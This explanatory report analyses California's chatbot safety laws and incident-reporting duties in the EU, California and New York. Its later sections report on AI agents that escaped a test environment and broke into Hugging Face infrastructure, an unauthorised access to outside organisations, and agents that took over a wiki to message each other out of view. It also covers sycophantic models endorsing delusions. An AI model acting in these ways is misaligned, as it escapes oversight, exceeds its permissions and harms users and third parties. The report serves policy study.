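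Nobody has the job of checking the numbers. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the health department told legislators that its existing staff could collect and publish the data, which suggests that the department doesn't plan to investigate the numbers. The law lets people sue if a violation injures them, but a wrong total in an annual report seems unlikely to injure anyone.

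The Office of Suicide Prevention, which receives the reports, may not be permanent. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) notes that state law allows the health department to have such an office but doesn't require it, so the department could close the office or merge it into another.

### What the July draft would have counted

The July 2025 draft of SB 243 required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It also required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary.

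TechNet and other trade groups argued that reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose models and do little for users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the large developers already had systems to flag suicidal thoughts and presumably counted the flags. It defended audits as a way to ensure that companies "aren't grading their own homework".

Amendments on 4 September 2025 removed the audits and replaced both counts with the count of referrals. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support, objecting to the loss of the audits and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports, among other changes.

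The count of detected cases would have been most useful alongside the count of referrals. If an operator had detected suicidal thoughts 5,000 times and issued 4,000 referrals, the state could have asked about the gap of 1,000. The referral count alone doesn't show that gap. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they no longer have to report the measurement.

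The other count was the only one that concerned the chatbot's own behaviour, but it would have been hard to interpret. It would have included times when a chatbot asked someone directly whether they were thinking about suicide, as crisis counsellors often do, as well as times when it suggested suicide. An auditor could have separated the two by reading a sample. Without audits, the legislature had some reason to drop this count, though it could have asked operators to report how often the chatbot encouraged suicide.

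### Four ways for referrals to double

Suppose an operator reports 4,000 referrals in one year and 8,000 in the next. In the invented figures below, the classifier raises no false alarms.

| | Users | Share in crisis | Share of those detected | Referrals per person detected | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 0.1% | 40% | 1 | 4,000 |
| Second year, more users | 20 million | 0.1% | 40% | 1 | 8,000 |
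| Second year, more distress | 10 million | 0.2% | 40% | 1 | 8,000 |
| Second year, better detection | 10 million | 0.1% | 80% | 1 | 8,000 |
| Second year, repeated referrals | 10 million | 0.1% | 40% | 2 | 8,000 |

The public would see the same two numbers whether distress had increased or detection had improved. A steady total can also mislead. If distress doubled while the classifier's detection rate fell from 40% to 20%, the operator would report 4,000 referrals again.

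As with crash reports, careful companies would look worse, because an operator with no working classifier would report almost no referrals.

If companies also published the number of users and the number of people who received at least one referral, readers could recognise growth in use and repeated referrals. To tell whether distress had increased or detection had improved, readers would also need the classifier's error rates or an estimate of distress from a random sample of conversations.

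### How SB 1119 changed before it passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its new chapter on children's safety is called Adam's Law, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. The bill changed considerably after the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it on 1 July, and some summaries still describe the earlier version.

| Subject | June 2026 version | Law as signed |
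|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a release or substantial change |
| Audits | Every year | By January 2029, then every two years |
| Full audit reports | All go to the Attorney General | The Attorney General can request one for cause |
| Attorney General's public report on audits | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Anonymised and aggregated data | None |
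| Incident reports from third parties | Sent to the operator, and open to others who report | Sent to the operator |
| Warning to parents | Within 12 hours, if the accounts are linked | As soon as practicable, or a direct link to a crisis line instead |

Almost every change reduced what people outside the company would learn.

### Covered harm and the risk assessment

The law defines a "covered harm" as one of four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of a companion chatbot:

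- physical or financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable
- severe psychological or emotional harm that was reasonably foreseeable, judged by its effect on a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination.

The June version covered only harm "proximately caused" by a chatbot, a legal term meaning that the cause is close enough to the harm for a court to assign responsibility. The final law drops "proximately", which may broaden the definition somewhat, but the chatbot must still have caused the harm.

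A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the standard for emotional harm nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. That criticism is fair, and the definition also seems too narrow. A reply that would barely trouble a reasonable child might devastate one who is already depressed, and that emotional harm would apparently not count, although any foreseeable physical injury that followed would.

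Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, summarise its test results for each covered harm, describe its methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must publish a "child safety policy" that describes its protections in general terms, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

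The June version also required the assessment to consider "empirical data from actual use". The final law does not, so an operator could comply with test results alone. Tests before release would not measure how often real children talk to a chatbot late at night.

Another weakness is that the operator is the first to judge whether a modification is "substantial", which requires a material change in how the chatbot functions or performs. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so under this rule it might sincerely have decided that the sycophantic version needed no new assessment.

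### When a child is in danger

If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as long as this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, such as 988, the American suicide hotline.

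This duty applies whatever caused the danger, which fixes a serious flaw in the June version. But the threshold is high, and its wording is almost the same as that of the one under which OpenAI decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A child who talks about suicide every week but never mentions a time might not meet it, though the chatbot would still have to refer the child to a crisis service.

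If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. For at least three years, it must also keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in a form that can be exported, and may not delete the account. The duty to keep records also applies whenever the operator has warned a parent about an imminent threat.

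The duty to preserve records applies when an operator knows that a child died or self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". This most naturally means that the conversations led to the harm. An operator that denied this, as OpenAI does about Adam Raine, could argue that it had no such knowledge. The phrase could also mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, which would make sense for a child who describes an injury but hardly for one who has died. Requiring operators to preserve records whenever they learn of a child's death, from any source, would avoid this ambiguity.

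The records would help a family learn what happened, and parents can still use California's privacy law to request their child's data. But the duty covers only conversations, not classifier scores or notes by employees who reviewed the account, which would show what the company knew.

The operator doesn't have to tell the state about the death at all. This is the largest gap in the law as a reporting system. The maker of an infusion pump must tell the FDA about a death that the pump may have caused. The maker of a chatbot that it knows contributed to a child's death must tell a parent and keep the file. (California's SB 53 does require some incident reports to the state, but for a different class of danger.)

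These duties apply only to companies that allow children to use their chatbots. If a company bans under-18s but its age check wrongly lets a 15-year-old in, the duty to preserve records would apparently not apply to that child's conversations.

### Two channels for complaints

From July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must give third parties, such as a teacher or a friend's parent, a way to report incidents that involve a risk to a child. By January 2028, the Attorney General must set up a separate system for consumers to complain to the state about companion chatbots.

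Neither channel requires anyone to publish figures, so an operator could receive 5,000 reports in a year without telling the state or the public. The June version would have let people read each other's reports. The legislature could have protected privacy better by requiring monthly totals by type of harm instead.

The Attorney General's system will probably receive far fewer complaints than the operators. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers complained to sellers about eight times as often as to government agencies. If chatbot users behave the same way, the Attorney General's office would receive about 100 complaints about a company that received 800 itself. That could be enough to start an investigation, but the office couldn't estimate the total without knowing what share of complaints reached it.

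Only public prosecutors can enforce the requirement for an operator's channel. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over some other violations that harm a child, such as a missing crisis protocol.

### Which audit rules apply

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit rules. The second applies if another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California's laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the second version should apply.

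Both versions require the first audit by January 2029, or before release for chatbots released after that, and another every two years. They also require an extra audit before any substantial modification that the operator's own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children, which gives operators a reason to conclude that the risk won't increase.

The auditor examines whether the operator has policies that comply with Adam's Law and has followed them. The report must also describe how the operator tested its safeguards, so the audit should be broader than EY's check of Meta's calculations. The audit doesn't cover the referral count, which falls under SB 243.

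#### Independence

The first version of the rules would have banned financial interests between auditor and operator, as well as audit fees that depend on the result. It would also have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version leaves out these requirements and relies on AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them.

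A registered auditor can't have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit its own work. It can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job with the operator in the previous 12 months. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the operator during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months afterward, but under the final law it ends with the audit. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a change of auditor after ten years, AB 1405 also doesn't require operators to change auditors periodically.

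AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards instead of its rules on independence. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had asked for something similar under SB 1119. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but much less with judging whether a chatbot responds safely to a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. AB 1405 requires other auditors to have the expertise the subject needs, while accountants rely on their profession's general rules about competence.

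An operator could also commission its first audit in 2028 from a firm that AB 1405's independence rules don't yet bind, because unregistered auditors may work until 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that applies doesn't define that term.

#### What the public will see

The operator keeps the full audit report but must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. A company officer must confirm that the summary for the Attorney General is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.

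The Attorney General can request the full report "for cause" and must keep it confidential, but can use it to enforce the law. That cause would most likely come from the summary, which the operator writes. If an auditor found that a crisis protocol failed in one test out of five, the operator might summarise this as "opportunities to strengthen crisis response", and the Attorney General would have little reason to request the full report. The rules would work better if the auditor wrote the summary.

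#### The revenue exemption

Until 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year don't need an audit. The cost to small companies is a reasonable concern, but revenue is a poor measure of risk. A company earning $2 billion from a general assistant that 50,000 Californian children use would need an audit, while one earning $40 million from a companion app that 200,000 use for several hours a day would not. A threshold based on the number of child users, or their hours of use, would direct audits to where children are more exposed.

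### From sycophancy to flattery

Unusually for legislation, the June version of SB 1119 defined sycophancy, describing it as validation whose main purpose or effect is engagement. Operators would have had to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning replies likely to have the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), this wording came from California's existing legal definition of "dark patterns", which are manipulative interface designs.

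The Chamber of Commerce coalition called the term pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a ban on specific conduct. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the rule was too vague to follow and might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

The final law instead requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. This is easier to test, because several people can read a reply to a child's poem and judge whether the praise is excessive. Under the June definition, they would have had to find out how the reply affected engagement and the child's autonomy.

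But the new wording misses much of what researchers mean by sycophancy, which doesn't depend on a warm tone. A chatbot could calmly tell a 14-year-old he was right to stop speaking to his only friend without praising him. It could also, without any praise, confirm a child's false belief with carefully selected examples, as the default model did to adults in Batista and Griffiths' experiment.

Other parts of the law would cover some of these cases. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of a child, or discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. None of these rules covers agreement with users in general, so a developer that wants to reduce sycophancy will need a stricter test than the law requires.

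### Industry, child-safety groups and OpenAI

Several of the changes between June and September match requests that groups had made to the committee.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the outside audits | TechNet | Kept, but less often |
| Audit every two years | Oakland Privacy | Adopted |
| Reduce the burden on startups | American Innovators Network | Audit exemption until 2032 |
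| Replace the definition of sycophancy | Chamber of Commerce coalition | Adopted |
| Remove punitive damages | Chamber of Commerce coalition | Adopted |
| Remove overlaps with SB 243 | TechNet | Mostly adopted |
| Ban simulated friendship and affection | A teachers' union | Adopted only for romantic interest and some related claims |
| Protect adults as well as children | Oakland Privacy | Rejected |

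The changes weren't all victories for industry. Oakland Privacy, which asked for audits every two years, wanted a stronger bill overall.

TechNet's best argument was that SB 243's reports wouldn't begin until July 2027, so legislators had no record to show whether the first law was working. But those reports will contain a referral count that could rise for good or bad reasons, so waiting for them would not have helped much. The coalition also said that audits under European law cause significant expense and a "continuous loop of auditing".

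SB 1119 deleted SB 243's special rules for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, to address TechNet's complaint about overlap. The deletion has no start date, so it should take effect in January 2027, six months before the replacement rules. This gap looks like a drafting mistake, and it would leave California with no specific rule on break reminders for children during those months.

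Child-safety groups broadly supported the bill. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it, as did Children Now and Encode, who wanted it to be stronger. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective would support it only if it included provisions from a New York bill.

OpenAI contributed to SB 1119 indirectly. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill sponsored by Common Sense Media because he thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Early in 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure whose provisions included age checks, risk assessments and audits. A coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its content and to the idea of OpenAI writing its own rules, and Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework as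 a starting point for SB 1119. The committee's list of supporters and opponents doesn't include OpenAI.

OpenAI had therefore proposed audits in public while trade groups opposed them. That doesn't show how strict an audit it would have accepted.

### AB 1988 and human review

AB 1988, a separate 2026 California bill, would have produced more informative reports. If a user expressed a credible intention to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have shown a warning and the 988 hotline number. After a second such message within 72 hours, it would have stopped replying until a human moderator had read the messages in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. Operators would have reported on these pauses to the Office of Suicide Prevention each year from January 2028.

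Counting pauses that end only after human review is better than counting referrals, because someone has checked each case. Such pauses would also leave a record of decisions not to act, which the public lacked after Tumbler Ridge.

The work might be manageable for a large operator. If 24,000 Californians a week showed signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT (again assuming that 2% of its users live there), and one in ten triggered a pause, reviewers would have 2,400 cases a week. At ten minutes each, these would take 400 hours, or the time of about ten full-time staff. The greater risk is to users, who might be talking to the chatbot because nobody else is awake and would have to wait for a moderator. According to the Assembly Committee on Health, the bill's author was also concerned that the definition of a crisis could be too broad and lead to pauses over low-risk remarks.

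The privacy committee passed AB 1988 14–0 on 16 April 2026, and the health committee considered it five days later. It is unclear whether the bill got any further. SB 1119 doesn't include AB 1988's pauses or reports.

### Reports in other states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require a disclosure that the chatbot is an AI system and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues don't list public reporting among the features common to these laws.

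At least two other states, Washington and Oregon, require chatbot operators to publish the information online. They adapted California's reporting rule, which has operators send it to a state agency instead, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Washington and Oregon enacted their laws within about a week of each other in March 2026 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Both laws take effect in 2027.

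Oregon's chatbot operators must post their referral counts and protocols by 31 December each year, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. They must also explain how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This is useful because another hotline number may do little for someone who has already ignored several. Amendments published by the Oregon Legislature show that an earlier draft would have sent the reports to the Oregon Health Authority.

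Publishing on each operator's website is quicker than waiting for an agency, but researchers will have to find every page, and an operator could quietly revise an old figure. California's office could keep all the reports in one place. A state could easily require operators both to publish on their websites and to report to a central office.

Comparing the totals an operator publishes in California and Oregon for the same year may show whether it counts each state's residents separately. It probably does if the California total is about nine times Oregon's, roughly the ratio of the two populations, and evidently does not if the totals are the same.

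More states may adopt reporting rules, but the usefulness of those rules will depend partly on which products they cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. If a reporting law exempted general-purpose chatbots, its figures would omit the products on which the largest published estimate of users in crisis is based.

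## Serious-incident duties in the European Union, California and New York

California's two chatbot laws don't require an operator to tell the state that a user has died. Other laws require AI developers to report "incidents" to a government, but lawmakers wrote most of them with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over models in mind. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

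The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general models.

| | Who reports | To whom | First deadline | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | National authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Nothing required | Postponed |
| EU, most capable models | Developer of the model | AI Office | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice) | Nothing required | In force |
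| California, SB 53 | Developer of the model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of the model | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### The EU's definition

Under the AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

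Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause. A similar rule on alterations would be valuable for chatbots, because a developer can replace a model within hours.

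An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most general chatbots will still fall outside these duties because ordinary conversation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Since August 2025, developers of general models "with systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the high-risk duty in detail but does not cover the duty for general models. It is still a useful clue, since both duties use the same definition of a serious incident.

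### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies the missing deadlines. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused to.

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, a developer must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The limit for a death is 10 days. The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a developer that learned on 3 March of its model's part in a death would have to report by 13 March and send updates by 10 April, 8 May and 5 June. If it resolved the incident on 20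 June, its final report would be due by 19 August.

It is hard to say when a developer has "resolved" a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. The developer can restore an earlier model in a day, but finding out whether the replaced model contributed to the death could take years.

The report must give the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's involvement and any corrective action. It must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. In a case of delusion, the chain of events might be that a user mentioned a suspicion, the chatbot agreed, its memory stored the suspicion as a fact, and later conversations built on it. The root cause might be that the company had trained the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, which may also explain thousands of other cases.

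Companies that sign the Code must also look for incidents by monitoring news stories, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. Carmakers have no such duty under NHTSA's order.

The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its comparison appears to date from late 2025, so some of these companies may have published one since.

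### What California and New York count

SB 53 applies to companies that train a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
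- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

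The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition and differs mainly in its deadline. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a company that delays investigating may be able to delay reporting. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, a point that is harder to postpone.

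Both laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This resembles the duty that many people wanted OpenAI to have before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it does not cover one user's alarming conversations, because they are not a critical safety incident.

The states require much less information than the Code does. Their forms require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Neither form requires a root cause. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's new office may issue regulations that require more information after an incident.

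Members of the public can use the same forms. Officials must review what developers send, but they only "may" review what the public sends.

Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The yearly summaries go to the governor and legislators, and will combine all incidents without naming companies. Since few companies train such models, a summary might contain only one or two incidents, with very little detail. Both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if there is one. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California might not.

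### One death under each definition

In this invented case, a 46-year-old man talks to a general-purpose chatbot every day for five months. He comes to believe that his doctors are conspiring against him, and the chatbot repeatedly tells him the evidence supports this. He stops treatment for a heart condition and dies. His daughter finds the conversations and sends them to the developer, which trains one of the most advanced models.

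The table also includes two other invented cases. In one, a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that two medicines are safe together, and she spends a week in hospital with kidney damage. In the other, a sycophantic update reaches 50 million people before the developer withdraws it after three days.

| | Death after a delusion | False medical answer | Sycophantic update | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
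| EU, high-risk systems | No | No | No | "High-risk" |
| EU, most capable models | Probably | Probably | Only if serious harm follows | "Directly or indirectly leads to" |
| California and New York | No | No | No | "Catastrophic risk" |

#### In the EU

Only the duty for general models is likely to cover the man's death. He decided to stop treatment himself, so the chatbot contributed indirectly at most, but the definition covers his case because it includes the word "indirectly".

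The developer could still argue that there was no "incident or malfunctioning", because the chatbot was working normally. The Commission's draft guidance weakens this argument because, according to the law firm Hunton, it counts "unexpected behaviors" as well as errors and downtime. But a developer that already knew its model endorsed delusions might claim that this behaviour was expected.

A developer could also deny that the conversations led to the death, as OpenAI does about Adam Raine. American device makers can't rely on such a denial as easily, because they must report any death that their product "may have" contributed to. The EU's definition contains no such phrase. Under Article 73, though, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough, and the AI Office would have little reason to demand more certainty from the developers of general models.

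The distinction between a model and a system matters if the man used a companion app whose maker rents the model from a larger company. The app is an AI system but not a high-risk one, so its maker has no duty to report. The model's developer has that duty, but it may never hear of the death, and the app's maker may hold the account and the saved memories. The Code requires developers to give such customers a channel for reporting incidents, but can't make the customers use it.

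#### In California and New York

One death is far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even if the same chatbot had led 60 people to stop treatment and die, the developer could dispute that this was a "single incident", and the model would still not have done anything on the list. Agreeing with a delusion isn't a cyberattack or help with a weapon, and few prosecutors would call it murder. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a separate crime in California, and it isn't on the list either.

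The daughter's best argument would be "loss of control", because a single death is enough for that part of the definition and neither law defines the phrase. If the developer had instructed the model not to endorse delusions and it endorsed them anyway, she could argue that the developer had lost control of it. The developer would answer that it could have switched the model off at any time. She would also have to show that the loss of control caused the death, since this part of the definition doesn't mention indirect causes.

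#### The false medical answer and the sycophantic update

For the woman with kidney damage, the EU's test is whether the harm to her health was "serious", and a week in hospital probably meets it. The draft guidance contains a similar example. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reports that an AI system's incorrect medical analysis counts even if it does harm only after a clinician acts on it. It presumably also counts if the patient acts on it herself. If the developer had sold the chatbot as a medical device, Article 73 might eventually apply too, but for such devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries would fall under the EU's medical device rules.

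The sycophantic update is the hardest of the three to fit into these laws. The EU's definition depends on harm, so the developer has nothing to report until it learns that the update led to a death, an injury or another listed harm. The developer might ask whether flattering 50 million people breached their fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman, the draft guidance counts only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. The update reached enough people to meet the scale requirement, but the guidance's examples concern discrimination in areas such as hiring and credit, which has little in common with flattery.

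In California and New York, the update would not count even if it caused users large financial losses. If each user lost $25 by following bad advice, the total of $1.25 billion would exceed the threshold for property damage, but the model would not have done anything on the list.

OpenAI has treated a real case of this kind as an incident. When the Future of Life Institute asked how it responds to incidents, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update as an example of successfully restoring an earlier model.

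### Why the thresholds are so high

According to SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators wanted to alert officials to serious dangers from the most advanced models, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, without burdening smaller companies. The reports go to an emergency office, which needs a small number of warnings that it can act on quickly. If it also received every death with a possible link to a chatbot, it could miss a report of a model out of control among hundreds of cases that would take months to assess. The law was also a political compromise, since Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

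A law can set a high threshold for reporting without clearly defining which incidents meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares a federal proposal that also uses the phrase "critical safety incident" to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

The strongest objection is that the threshold excludes nearly everything chatbot users report. Each of the 185 reports of mental-health harm in Morrin and colleagues' study concerned one affected person, so probably none of them was a critical safety incident. Wei and Heim list psychological manipulation and harm to mental health among the dangers of AI that traditional safety science doesn't anticipate. They suggest that reporting systems for many parts of society may be justified as less severe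 incidents become more common.

The high threshold also limits SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It would not have protected an OpenAI tester who wanted to warn the authorities that the GPT-4o update was too flattering.

California's chatbot laws don't require operators to report deaths, which weakens a possible defense of the threshold, that individual harm belongs in other laws. The state could also serve both aims by sorting reports by urgency, as the FDA does for drugs. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as they must now, and send reports of individual deaths and serious injuries to a health agency every quarter.

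The threshold may be too high even for the dangers that legislators had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Cyberattacks are on the law's list of conduct, but they count only if the harm is catastrophic. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

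SB 53's built-in review is unlikely to correct this. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise legislators on updating the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law doesn't require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident". New York's office, by contrast, can recommend any change to the RAISE Act in its yearly report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

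### Reports filed so far

No incident report under SB 53 is publicly known, and California's first summary isn't due until 2027. Omissions would also be hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident. New York's maximum will be $3 million for repeated violations.

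The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes requests to the two companies about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies to these cases.

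OpenAI has filed at least one formal incident report in the EU, about a dormant German wiki that the company's agents took over and used to message each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

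OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In another case, the RubyGems incident, the Commission said it was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

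The incidents that have become public under these rules concern AI agents and computer systems. No report about the death or injury of a chatbot user has become public, although the EU's definition can cover a single death. Developers may have filed such reports privately, since the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. The wiki report became public because the Commission's spokesperson confirmed it.
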